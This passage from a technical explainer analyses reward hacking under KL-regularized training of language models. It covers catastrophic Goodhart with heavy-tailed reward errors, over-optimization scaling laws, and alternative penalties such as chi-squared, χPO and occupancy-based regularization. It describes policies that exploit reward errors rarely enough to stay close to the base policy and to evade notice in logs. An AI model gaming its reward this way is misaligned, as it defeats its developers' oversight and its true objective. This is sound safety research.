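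With a tail of t⁻³ and c = 10, q is one in a billion and p is 1% at t = 1,000. The formula's first term, p·ln(p/q), is 0.01 × ln(10,000,000) = 0.161 and its second is −0.010, so the divergence is about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, q is 10⁻¹⁸ and p is one in 100,000, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. In both cases the mean rises by about 15, above the minimum of about 10, because the average score above t is 1.5t with this tail.

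The gain can also be much larger. With c = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, the mean rises by about 1,500 for 0.03 nats.

For large t, the divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/q). In a heavy-tailed distribution, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. With an exponential tail of e⁻ᵗ, ln(1/q) equals t, and the same construction has a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold. With a normal distribution, the smallest divergence that raises the mean by 10 standard deviations is 50 nats.

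All of this is consistent with the earlier bound on a single event. At t = 1,000,000, the extreme outcomes still happen only once in 100,000 episodes, but each adds so much reward that they account for most of the average. They are also 10¹³ times as likely as under the base policy.

Replacing the KL budget with a fixed KL penalty does not help. The optimal policy π ∝ β·exp(U/λ) exists only if exp(U/λ) has a finite average under the base policy β. When U is heavy-tailed, that average is infinite, and the penalized objective has no maximum, however large λ is.

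### From reward distributions to language models

Theorem 1 concerns a distribution of scores, but developers train a policy that writes one token at a time. Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues extends the result to settings where each action has a fixed effect and the reward depends only on the final state. Text generation fits this description because the policy adds each token to the text so far and a reward model scores the finished response.

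The proof multiplies the probability of every complete text by a factor that depends only on the text's score. Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the reweighted and original distributions of texts equals the divergence between their distributions of scores. The new policy picks each token with the probability that it follows the preceding tokens under the reweighted distribution. The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose environment responds unpredictably.

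If V is light-tailed, a small KL divergence also limits how much average utility can rise. For a normally distributed V, the limit is √(2·KL) standard deviations, which is 0.55 at 0.15 nats and 0.02 at 0.0003 nats. Together, these results imply catastrophic Goodhart, in which reward can grow without limit as the divergence shrinks toward zero, while any gain in utility disappears.

The theorem sets no lower bound on utility, because the effect on utility depends on what the extreme outcomes are. If they are harmful enough, they could outweigh everything else the policy does even if they occur in only one in 100,000 episodes. The theorem does require the base policy to give these outcomes some probability, so a base policy that matched human behavior exactly would still rule out anything that people have zero probability of doing.

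A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post that led to the paper, objected to the word "catastrophic" because ending up no better than the base policy isn't very bad. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a machine learning term for a model losing an old skill when it learns a new one. The objection seems right for a chatbot that only fails to improve, but it is weaker when the base policy is unsafe or when developers relied on the reward to make the model safe.

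### When light tails are enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V is unbounded above, the average utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as λ falls to zero. Strictly, the tails must shrink faster than every exponential, because otherwise no optimal policy exists once λ is small.

If utility V and error X are normally distributed, the optimum raises average utility by Var(V)/λ and average error by Var(X)/λ. With a standard deviation of 1 for V and 2 for X, only a fifth of the extra reward is utility, but utility keeps growing as optimization gets stronger.

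The same contrast appears in a simpler model of optimization, which keeps only the outcomes where U is at least t and then raises t. This model uses slightly stricter definitions of light-tailed and heavy-tailed. If the error is light-tailed and independent of V, average utility among these outcomes grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, average utility returns to its original level. When V and the error X are both normal, a very large U usually combines a fairly large V with a fairly large X, because an extreme value of either is so improbable. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very large U most likely comes from one extreme error, so it provides almost no information about V.

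Kwa and colleagues checked this by simulation. They drew as many as 65,536 pairs of utility V and error X and kept the pair with the highest sum. In most of these tests, utility had twice the standard deviation of the error. With normal errors, the utility of the winning pair kept rising with more draws. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked after between 100 and 1,000 draws and then declined. With the heaviest-tailed error, it never rose much above zero.

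El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between the goal and the measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

### Why independence matters

The reassuring results require the error to be independent of utility, and real reward errors probably aren't. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample showing that it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of utility. Let utility V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Otherwise the error is zero.

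If we keep only outcomes where U is at least 10, almost all of them are mediocre. A mediocre outcome with a large error reaches 10 with a probability of about 4 in 10 million, while an accurately scored outcome would need V ≥ 10, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Among the outcomes that pass, V averages about 0.6, and this average approaches 1 as the threshold rises. (The calculation gives a limit of 1, not the 0 stated in the paper, because a mediocre outcome with a higher V needs slightly less error to pass.) As λ falls, the average V under the optimal KL-penalized policy approaches the same limit.

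If the error's standard deviation had been 2 at every level of V, utility would have grown without limit. Making the reward perfectly accurate for the best and worst outcomes therefore made the result worse, because the best outcomes no longer received the positive errors they needed for their rewards to match those of overrated mediocre outcomes.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes a practical case with the same structure. A model writes N answers to a problem, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normally distributed, with a higher average for correct answers but a wider spread for wrong ones. Picking from a few answers then improves accuracy, but as N grows, the chance of picking a correct answer approaches zero. If the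 averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, the top score among wrong answers reaches the top score among correct ones at around N = 3,000. Picking from that many answers corresponds to a KL divergence of about 7 nats.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption in two models. In the first, V and X are jointly normal with covariance C. They prove that if V varies more than X, average utility still grows without limit as the threshold on U rises. The growth rate is (Var(V) + C)/(Var(V) + Var(X) + 2C), which can be negative when V varies less than X. With variances of 1 for V and 4 for X and a covariance of −1.5, average utility falls by about 0.25 for each unit increase in the threshold, even though neither variable is heavy-tailed.

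In the second model, utility cannot go below zero, the error is heavy-tailed, and large errors tend to occur where utility is low. Optimization then drives utility to its minimum. Utility falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so a lighter tail isn't always safer when utility and error are linked.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models. One was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant, built on the language model Pythia, and the other was the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Meta's Llama 2 chat model.

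The Pythia scores looked roughly normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores for the text written by Llama. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and included one outlier, but they were still consistent with light tails. The Llama sample matters more because a chat model is a much more realistic base policy than one that produces random tokens.

We can learn very little from a sample of 16,000 texts about outcomes much rarer than one in 16,000, and the worked example at t = 1,000 depends on a one-in-a-billion outcome. The researchers therefore also searched for high-scoring text directly, using an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's own writing. Its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the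 time and otherwise copied Llama would have a divergence of 0.01 × (1,340 + ln 0.01) ≈ 13 nats, but would raise the average reward by only 0.01 × 2.57 ≈ 0.03. A text this improbable would have to score around 100,000 to raise the average by 10 at about 0.13 nats.

This is good evidence that the particular text is not a low-KL exploit, but weaker evidence that no such exploit exists. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and it measured the probability of only one exact sequence. A trick that works in many wordings would have a much higher total probability. Light-tailed rewards also don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed, although Kwa and colleagues think exceptions are unlikely.

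More recently, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, that common open reward models often look light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were built for, but they find heavier tails under attack. For a stress test, they trained a small reward model and made its rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which greatly enlarges the extremes without changing the ranking of responses. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards with a KL penalty. Its training reward generally kept rising as it moved away from the base model, while its score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

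In a second experiment, the researchers left the rewards unaltered and trained a policy to attack a different reward model with unusual token sequences. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail during training, and a separate model's score eventually declined. Optimization can therefore produce extreme rewards that don't appear in ordinary samples. But this experiment measured the tail under a policy trained to find exploits, while Theorem 1 is about the tail under the base policy. The decline also came as the divergence grew, so neither experiment shows a huge gain at almost zero KL.

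*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the term "heavy tail" differently. It scales reward scores to lie between 0 and 1, then estimates their tails for 500 prompts and finds a wide range from light to heavy. In that paper, a heavy tail means that many responses score near the maximum, so the results are not evidence of the unbounded errors in Theorem 1.

The risk may be greater when rewards come from events in the world. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post presenting the paper's theorems, notes that financial returns and personal wealth are heavy-tailed, and that agents exploiting bugs in physics simulators often reach values thousands of times greater than normal. An agent rewarded for its expected wealth could do best with a policy that has a tiny chance of hacking its bank balance to an enormous figure.

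### Over-optimization curves

Reward models can fail badly even if their errors have light tails. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized language models against the proxies, and tracked the "gold" score that the large model gave their outputs.

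The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves that fit best were

- selecting the best of N responses: d·(α − β′·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(α − β′·ln d)

where α and β′ are constants fitted separately for each method. By these formulas, the gold score is back where it started at four times the KL divergence of its peak for best-of-N, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results at about 10. Larger proxy models and more training data led to better gold scores.

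Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty didn't improve the score at any given distance. They caution that this finding could be sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimization.

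Later work found the same kind of curve in training methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

The decline in the gold score is puzzling if reward errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, because utility should then keep rising. Gao and colleagues noted this for normally distributed independent noise and concluded that something else must cause the decline. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on utility, in that texts with large errors may also tend to be bad. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models they tested. Dependence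 seems more plausible, since it can produce a decline even with light tails and the open models showed little sign of heavy ones, but neither study tests it directly.

The effect of reward errors also depends on which responses they affect. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) models a reward that ranks most responses correctly but reverses the order of the best ones. The resulting policy looks acceptable at a small KL divergence, but its win rate falls sharply as the divergence grows, because the factor exp(U/λ) concentrates the optimized policy on the responses that the reward ranks wrongly.

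### Bounded and clipped rewards

The simplest way to block catastrophic Goodhart is to bound the reward. If every episode's reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2), which is 0.27 for a KL of 0.15 nats and 0.012 for a KL of 0.0003 nats.

The limit has to apply to the reward for each outcome. Limiting only a function of the average reward can make the problem worse. Once the average is high enough, more reward adds almost nothing, so the best way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL divergence. Rare, extreme exploits can reach that limit with the least divergence, and Kwa and colleagues show that every near-optimal policy then has almost the same utility as the base policy. Limiting the reward for each step is also weaker than limiting the total, because the total can still grow with the length of the task.

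Clipping replaces any reward beyond a cutoff with the cutoff itself. It has worked well in research on Atari games, where programs commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, clipping can introduce a new error into the reward. For example, a trading agent receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both are beyond the cutoff.

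Bounding the reward removes the large gains available at almost no divergence, but a bounded reward can still be wrong, and an optimizer with several nats of KL divergence available can exploit the remaining errors. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and the silent teacher's rewards were also in that range for each reply. Another option is to replace the KL penalty with one that rises faster for large density ratios, such as chi-squared divergence.

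### Would training find these policies?

Theorem 1 proves that policies with very high reward and very small divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, because the penalized objective has no maximum. In that case, utility might grow too.

They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. They compare three things an optimizer can change: the quality of ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Suppose it uses an exploit worth 10¹² in one of every 100,000 episodes, which adds 10 million to the average reward. Using the exploit 1% more often would add another 100,000, probably far more than any improvement in ordinary responses could. The optimizer would then get the most reward by using its KL budget on exploits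 and letting ordinary responses get worse.

Kwa and colleagues produced this kind of failure by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia language model with a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a fixed divergence. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than normal. Later, its responses contained "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The experiment shows that ordinary training on a reward with heavy-tailed error can produce absurd output, though Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

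That exploit was easy to find because using "the" a little more often immediately raised the reward. Rarer exploits are harder to find. With a tail of t⁻³, the highest score among a million episodes from the base policy is typically around 100. With that score as the threshold and c = 10, the resulting policy has a divergence of about 1.06 nats, which is still small, but it exploits the reward in 10% of episodes, which is easy to notice. The policy with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats depends on outcomes with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which training would essentially never sample by chance.

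A reader of the earlier post similarly objected that training would normally have to encounter the extreme rewards to learn such a policy, and that developers could easily spot them as outliers. In response, the post was edited to say that it could be "difficult", rather than "impossible", to tell such a policy from the base policy by its actions. The objection is strong for present methods if someone checks the logs and the extreme values don't look like legitimate successes. It would be weaker for a system that can work out how its reward is calculated, or that learns from situations it only simulates internally, because the first extreme reward in the logs could come from an exploit the system had already planned.

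## Divergences that limit rare actions more tightly

KL divergence lets rare actions become common because it averages only the logarithm of the density ratio, π(a)/β(a). If the optimized policy π makes an action 22,000 times as likely as the base policy β does, that logarithm is only about 10. Other divergences give large ratios much more weight, so limiting them can keep the probability of a rare action far lower.

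### Total variation, chi-squared and the Rényi family

The total variation distance between two policies π and β is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If it is at most c, then π(E) ≤ β(E) + c for every event E.

Chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio under π, minus one:

χ²(π||β) = Σ π(a) · [π(a)/β(a)] − 1, summed over all actions a.

As with KL divergence, merging all outcomes into "E happens" and "E doesn't happen" cannot increase it. With p for π(E) and q for β(E), the chi-squared divergence of the two resulting coins is (p − q)²/[q(1 − q)]. Solving for p gives

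π(E) ≤ β(E) + √(χ² · β(E)).

This limit shrinks with the square root of β(E), whereas the limit from KL shrinks only with the logarithm.

The Rényi family, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, connects these measures. For any order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(π||β) = [1/(α − 1)] · ln Σ π(a)^α · β(a)^(1−α).

Higher orders give large density ratios more weight. As α falls toward 1, the Rényi divergence approaches KL. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). As α grows without limit, it approaches the maximum divergence, which is the logarithm of the largest density ratio for any action. Merging outcomes and dropping the term for "E doesn't happen" gives a bound for a budget of b nats:

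π(E) ≤ [e^b · β(E)]^((α−1)/α).

The exponent is 1/2 at order 2 and 1 for maximum divergence. At order 1, which is KL divergence, the exponent is zero and the formula gives no information, so the bound for KL has to come from the two-coin formula.

### Ten nats at three orders

With a budget of 10 nats, the largest possible π(E) is:

| β(E) | KL (order 1) | Order 2 | Maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
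| One in a million | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |
| One in a billion | 52% | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| One in a trillion | 39% | 0.015% | 0.000002% |

For the one-in-a-billion action, the limits are about 0.52 for KL, 0.005 for the order-2 divergence and 0.00002 for the maximum divergence. Making the action a thousand times rarer lowers the KL limit by only a quarter, but divides the order-2 limit by about 32 and the maximum-divergence limit by 1,000.

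The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of higher orders, because a limit of ten nats at a higher order also allows less useful change. Suppose the actions follow a normal distribution and the optimizer wants to shift its mean without changing its spread. Ten nats of KL allow a shift of 4.5 standard deviations, and ten nats at order 2 allow 3.2. A limit on maximum divergence allows no shift at all, since any shift makes the density ratio grow without bound in the tail.

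The higher orders also lose their advantage once the budget is large enough. A policy can make E certain with a density ratio of 1/β(E) on every outcome it can produce, so ln(1/β(E)) nats are enough at every order, as with KL. The higher orders keep E rare only when the budget is well below that amount.

A divergence budget still has to cover the whole episode. If successive choices are independent, 1 + χ² for the episode is the product of its values at each step. Suppose the human model chooses between two options with equal probability at each of thirty steps, and the policy always takes the required one. The policy's chi-squared divergence is only 1 at each step but about a billion over the episode.

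### Why total variation is worse than KL

Cohen and colleagues argue that other measures behave much worse than KL divergence, and give total variation as an example. Their Theorem 2 considers the policy that maximizes expected reward within a total variation limit. If this policy makes an action more likely than the base policy does, that action must be optimal for expected reward. When reward-optimal behavior is dangerous, the limit therefore allows the actions it was meant to prevent.

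This happens because total variation measures how much probability moves, regardless of where it goes. Suppose the base policy gives a good answer 70% of the time, for a reward of 0.5, and a poor answer 30% of the time, for a reward of 0.2. It also has a one-in-a-billion chance of hacking the reward, which earns 1. Under a total variation limit of 0.1, the policy with the highest expected reward moves 10 percentage points from poor answers to the hack. Good answers stay at 70%, even though they earn more than poor ones.

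The result would be the same if the hack's original probability were one in 10¹⁰⁰, or zero. A total variation limit can therefore fail to prevent the hack even when the anchor perfectly copies a human policy that would never hack the reward. Any finite KL limit would rule out the hack with that anchor.

Theorem 2 is a good reason to avoid total variation, but it doesn't show that KL is the best choice. Like KL, chi-squared and every Rényi divergence of order above 1 are infinite if π does something that β never does, and they limit rare events more tightly than KL does.

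### The effect on the optimal policy

When developers use a penalty instead of a budget, the difference is even larger. Maximizing E[U] − λ·χ²(π||β) gives

π(a) = β(a) · max(0, [U(a) − c]/(2λ)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The density ratio now grows linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no ratio can exceed 1 + R/(2λ).

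A chi-squared penalty mainly restrains actions that are rare under the base policy. In the earlier example, where a one-in-a-billion event E earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, a KL penalty with λ = 0.04 lets π do E 99% of the time. With a chi-squared penalty of the same weight, π does E only 13.5 times as often as the base policy, or about once in 74 million. λ would have to fall to about one billionth for π to do E half the time. But if the base policy already took the rewarded action 10% of the time, π would take it almost every time under either penalty with λ = 0.04.

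Chi-squared also helps with heavy-tailed reward errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in average reward is at most √(χ² · Var(U)), where Var(U) is the variance of the reward under the base policy. In the earlier example with a tail of t⁻³, raising the threshold from a thousand to a million lowered the KL divergence from 0.15 nats to 0.0003, but it raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to about 100 million. A small limit on chi-squared therefore rules out these policies. This works only if the reward has finite variance. With a tail of t⁻¹·⁵, the mean is finite but the variance isn't, and the same construction can again produce huge gains with almost no chi-squared divergence. A limit on maximum divergence still works in that case, because it requires only a finite mean.

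### Chi-squared preference optimization

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applies chi-squared divergence to language models trained on a fixed set of human preferences, collected before training. People compare pairs of responses sampled from the base policy, so the data cover its common responses well but its rare ones hardly at all.

A reward model fitted to such data can be accurate on average under β but badly wrong under π. The average error under π is at most √((1 + χ²) · ε²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from β and ε² is the mean squared error under β. If ε is 0.1 and χ² is 99, the average error under π can be as high as 1. A small KL divergence does not give a comparable bound. If β takes an action one time in a billion and π takes it 0.7% of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.1 nats, but χ² is about 46,000.

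Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four possible responses and a dataset of n comparisons. Half the time, the base policy gives a response worth 0.5. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), and one is worth 1 while the other is worth 0. The fourth response, also worth 0, has the remaining probability. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the learner may guess wrongly which of them is good.

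With n = 1,000, each rare response has a base probability of 0.05%. Under a KL penalty with λ = 0.072, the policy chooses the worthless one about half the time. Under the penalty that Huang and colleagues propose, with the same λ, it chooses the worthless one about 0.4% of the time and the decent response 99% of the time. A larger λ improves the KL policy, but even the best λ yields the decent response only about 94% of the time, because a stronger penalty also keeps more of the base policy's worthless responses.

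Their algorithm, χPO, is a small change to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy gives a response's reward as λ·ln(π/β) plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. DPO therefore treats λ·ln(π/β) as the model's implicit reward and adjusts π until the implicit rewards predict people's choices.

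χPO replaces ln z with z + ln z, where z is the density ratio. This function rises much faster, so the policy can express a large difference in reward with a modest change in probability. Take a response whose probability hasn't changed, and another whose reward is higher by 10λ. DPO makes the better response about 22,000 times as likely as under the base policy, while χPO makes it about 9 times as likely.

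The new function corresponds to a penalty that combines KL with chi-squared. Huang and colleagues define chi-squared as half the quantity used above. The chi-squared part limits large ratios. The KL part is included because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the link between reward and density ratio then breaks down.

The main theorem compares χPO with any other policy π*. With high probability, χPO's average true reward falls short of π*'s by at most a constant times

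√([1 + χ²(π*||β)] · ln N / n),

where N is the number of candidate policies. χPO therefore competes with any policy that the data cover well, and with enough data it is never much worse than the base policy, for which χ² is zero. DPO's guarantee depends instead on how well the data cover every policy it might choose, including the bad ones.

The theorem requires people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. The candidates must include the optimal policy under the combined penalty, and their implicit rewards must stay within a known range. The constant grows exponentially with the range of true rewards, and the best λ depends on which π* the developer wants to match. Huang and colleagues prove that without the Bradley–Terry assumption, no algorithm can achieve this kind of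 guarantee in general.

They tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to write summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the share of comparisons won against a baseline, averaged over three runs:

| λ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
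| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting for DPO, in the top row, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO tolerates long training and a weak penalty much better than DPO does. This is partly unsurprising, since the same λ holds χPO closer to the base policy. The experiment measures the quality of typical summaries, so it provides no direct evidence about rare harmful outputs.

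### Correlated proxies

χPO treats a whole response as one action, which fits a chatbot better than an agent whose actions change the situation it faces next. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study agents of that kind. They start from the observation that designers usually choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behavior. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed normally goes with shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

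Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy.

Let ΔU and ΔV be the gains in average proxy reward and average true reward over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations under that policy. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

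ΔV ≥ (1/r) · [ΔU − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The proof uses the part of the proxy U that the true reward V doesn't explain, which is U − rV when both rewards are in standardized units. This part has variance 1 − r² under the base policy β. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from β to π can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any gain in the proxy beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

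With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the subtracted term is 0.6. A policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations is therefore guaranteed to raise the true reward by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If it raises the proxy by only 0.5, the bound is negative, so improvement is not guaranteed.

By the same inequality, the proxy can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. To guarantee an improvement in the true reward, a policy's proxy gain must exceed a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum, which is 60% when r is 0.8 and 95% when r is 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive.

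### Penalizing visited states

The chi-squared divergence in Theorem 5.1 compares the two policies' occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, usually with later steps counting for less. Standard penalties compare only the two policies' action probabilities in the states π reaches.

Small differences in action can lead to very different states. In the simulation of a diabetic patient, the proxy rewards the agent for saving money on insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stays close to that policy's actions, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

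Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any penalty on the average difference in actions can fail in this way. In their construction, the base policy has a small chance at each step of moving permanently from a good state to a bad one, and the new policy doubles that chance. If the chance rises from 1% to 2%, the KL divergence is only 0.004 nats per step in the good state, but the discounted share of time in the bad state rises by a third. The theorem applies to averages per step. A limit on KL for the entire episode does restrict which states the agent reaches, because it compares the histories that the two policies produce, and those histories include the states.

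For a chatbot whose whole response counts as one action, comparing actions and comparing occupancy measures give the same result. In other environments, nobody can compute the occupancy measures exactly. Occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO) therefore trains a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and uses its output to estimate the density ratio.

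They tested it in five environments: the traffic and glucose simulators, a pandemic simulator whose proxy ignores the political damage lockdowns cause, RLHF with a small reward model as the proxy for a larger one, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy gives extra reward for standing where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

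| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | Occupancy, KL | Occupancy, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

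Without a penalty, every agent hacked its reward and did worse than the base policy. Penalizing divergence in occupancy instead of in actions usually helped more than switching from KL to chi-squared, especially in the glucose simulator, where penalties on actions produced no improvement over the base policy. Switching to chi-squared did help considerably in the tomato environment. In RLHF, the gain from chi-squared was smaller than the variation between runs with KL.

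These medians can hide serious failures. A variant that compared only states, using KL, had a median of −1.34 in traffic but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of its five runs must have gone badly wrong. The researchers also chose the best penalty weights using the true reward, which designers can't do when they have only a proxy.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the same definition of a proxy but prepare for the worst case. Their agent maximizes its reward under the least favorable true reward that still has a correlation of r with the proxy. They solve for that reward exactly, which gives the bound

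ΔV ≥ r·ΔU − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − ΔU²).

In the earlier example, with r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the newer bound raises the guaranteed gain in true reward from 0.375 to 0.46 standard deviations. But both bounds guarantee an improvement only when the proxy gain exceeds 0.6. Because the newer bound gives the exact worst case, no analysis could guarantee an improvement below that threshold from the correlation alone.

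In the same five environments, Liu and colleagues' method achieved better worst-case rewards than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. The true-reward result is more impressive, since the method optimizes the worst case directly. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features also shows which features an optimizer could exploit. The variant lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training.

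Liu and colleagues' most relevant finding for safety is that ORPO's agents still visited states that the base policy never visits, even though the penalty for doing so is infinite in theory. This happened because the original training procedure updated the discriminator too little, and training it more reduced the problem considerably. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator detected no such states, but they acknowledge that it may have failed to recognize rare events. A penalty that depends on a learned estimate of the density ratio is only as reliable as that estimate, and rare actions provide the least data for it.

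### Average reward and a single catastrophe

All of these reward guarantees concern averages, so good ordinary behavior can make up for an occasional catastrophe. Suppose a policy's ordinary behavior earns 0.5 standard deviations more true reward than the base policy, and a catastrophe lowers an episode's true reward by 100 standard deviations. The policy could cause a catastrophe in one episode out of 200 and still match the base policy's average.

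Assigning the catastrophe a much lower reward makes the average more sensitive to it, but also makes the correlation r impossible to measure. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward perfectly except for a one-in-a-billion event that lowers the true reward by 100,000 standard deviations of ordinary reward. This event alone lowers the true correlation to about 0.3. A designer who checked a million samples from the base policy would almost certainly miss it and estimate the correlation as 1. The theorem would still be correct, but the designer would use the wrong r and apply almost no penalty.

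For a specific catastrophe, the direct bound π(E) ≤ β(E) + √(χ² · β(E)) is more useful because it doesn't depend on the reward. When χ² compares occupancy measures, however, the bound limits the share of steps on which the agent does E, not the chance that it ever does. If the base policy takes an action once in a billion steps, a chi-squared divergence of 1 allows the agent to take it about once in 32,000 steps, or about 30 times in a million steps. The restriction is tighter if the action has lasting effects that the base policy rarely encounters, such as a monitoring system that stays off, because every later step adds to the divergence.

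### Errors in the anchor

Every limit in this section depends on β(E), the base policy's probability of the harmful event, and a stronger divergence does not correct that probability. In the yes-or-no example from Cohen and colleagues, π and β make the same error, so every divergence between them is zero.

The theorem about unprecedented events also holds for higher orders. Its proof limits the density ratio, and therefore the maximum divergence, so a budget of Δ bits permits the switch to simple behavior at every order. Higher orders help when the budget is smaller. In the earlier 30-bit example, if the imitator gives the switch no more weight than the proof guarantees, the switch has a probability of about one in a billion, and the table's limits for ten nats apply to it.

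This advantage shrinks if the imitator is more likely to take the harmful action than developers realize. Suppose they believe that β(E) is one in a billion, but it is actually 1%. With a budget of 1 nat, the optimized policy can do E 36% of the time under KL, 14% at order 2 and 2.7% under maximum divergence. With the 10 nats that looked safe at the higher orders, it can do E every time under all three divergences.

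## Caps on the density ratio: quantilizers and best-of-N sampling

A limit on maximum divergence is a cap on the density ratio. Developers can get such a cap without computing any divergence by sampling behavior from the base policy β and using the reward only to choose among the samples. Quantilizers and best-of-N sampling both work this way.

### Quantilizers

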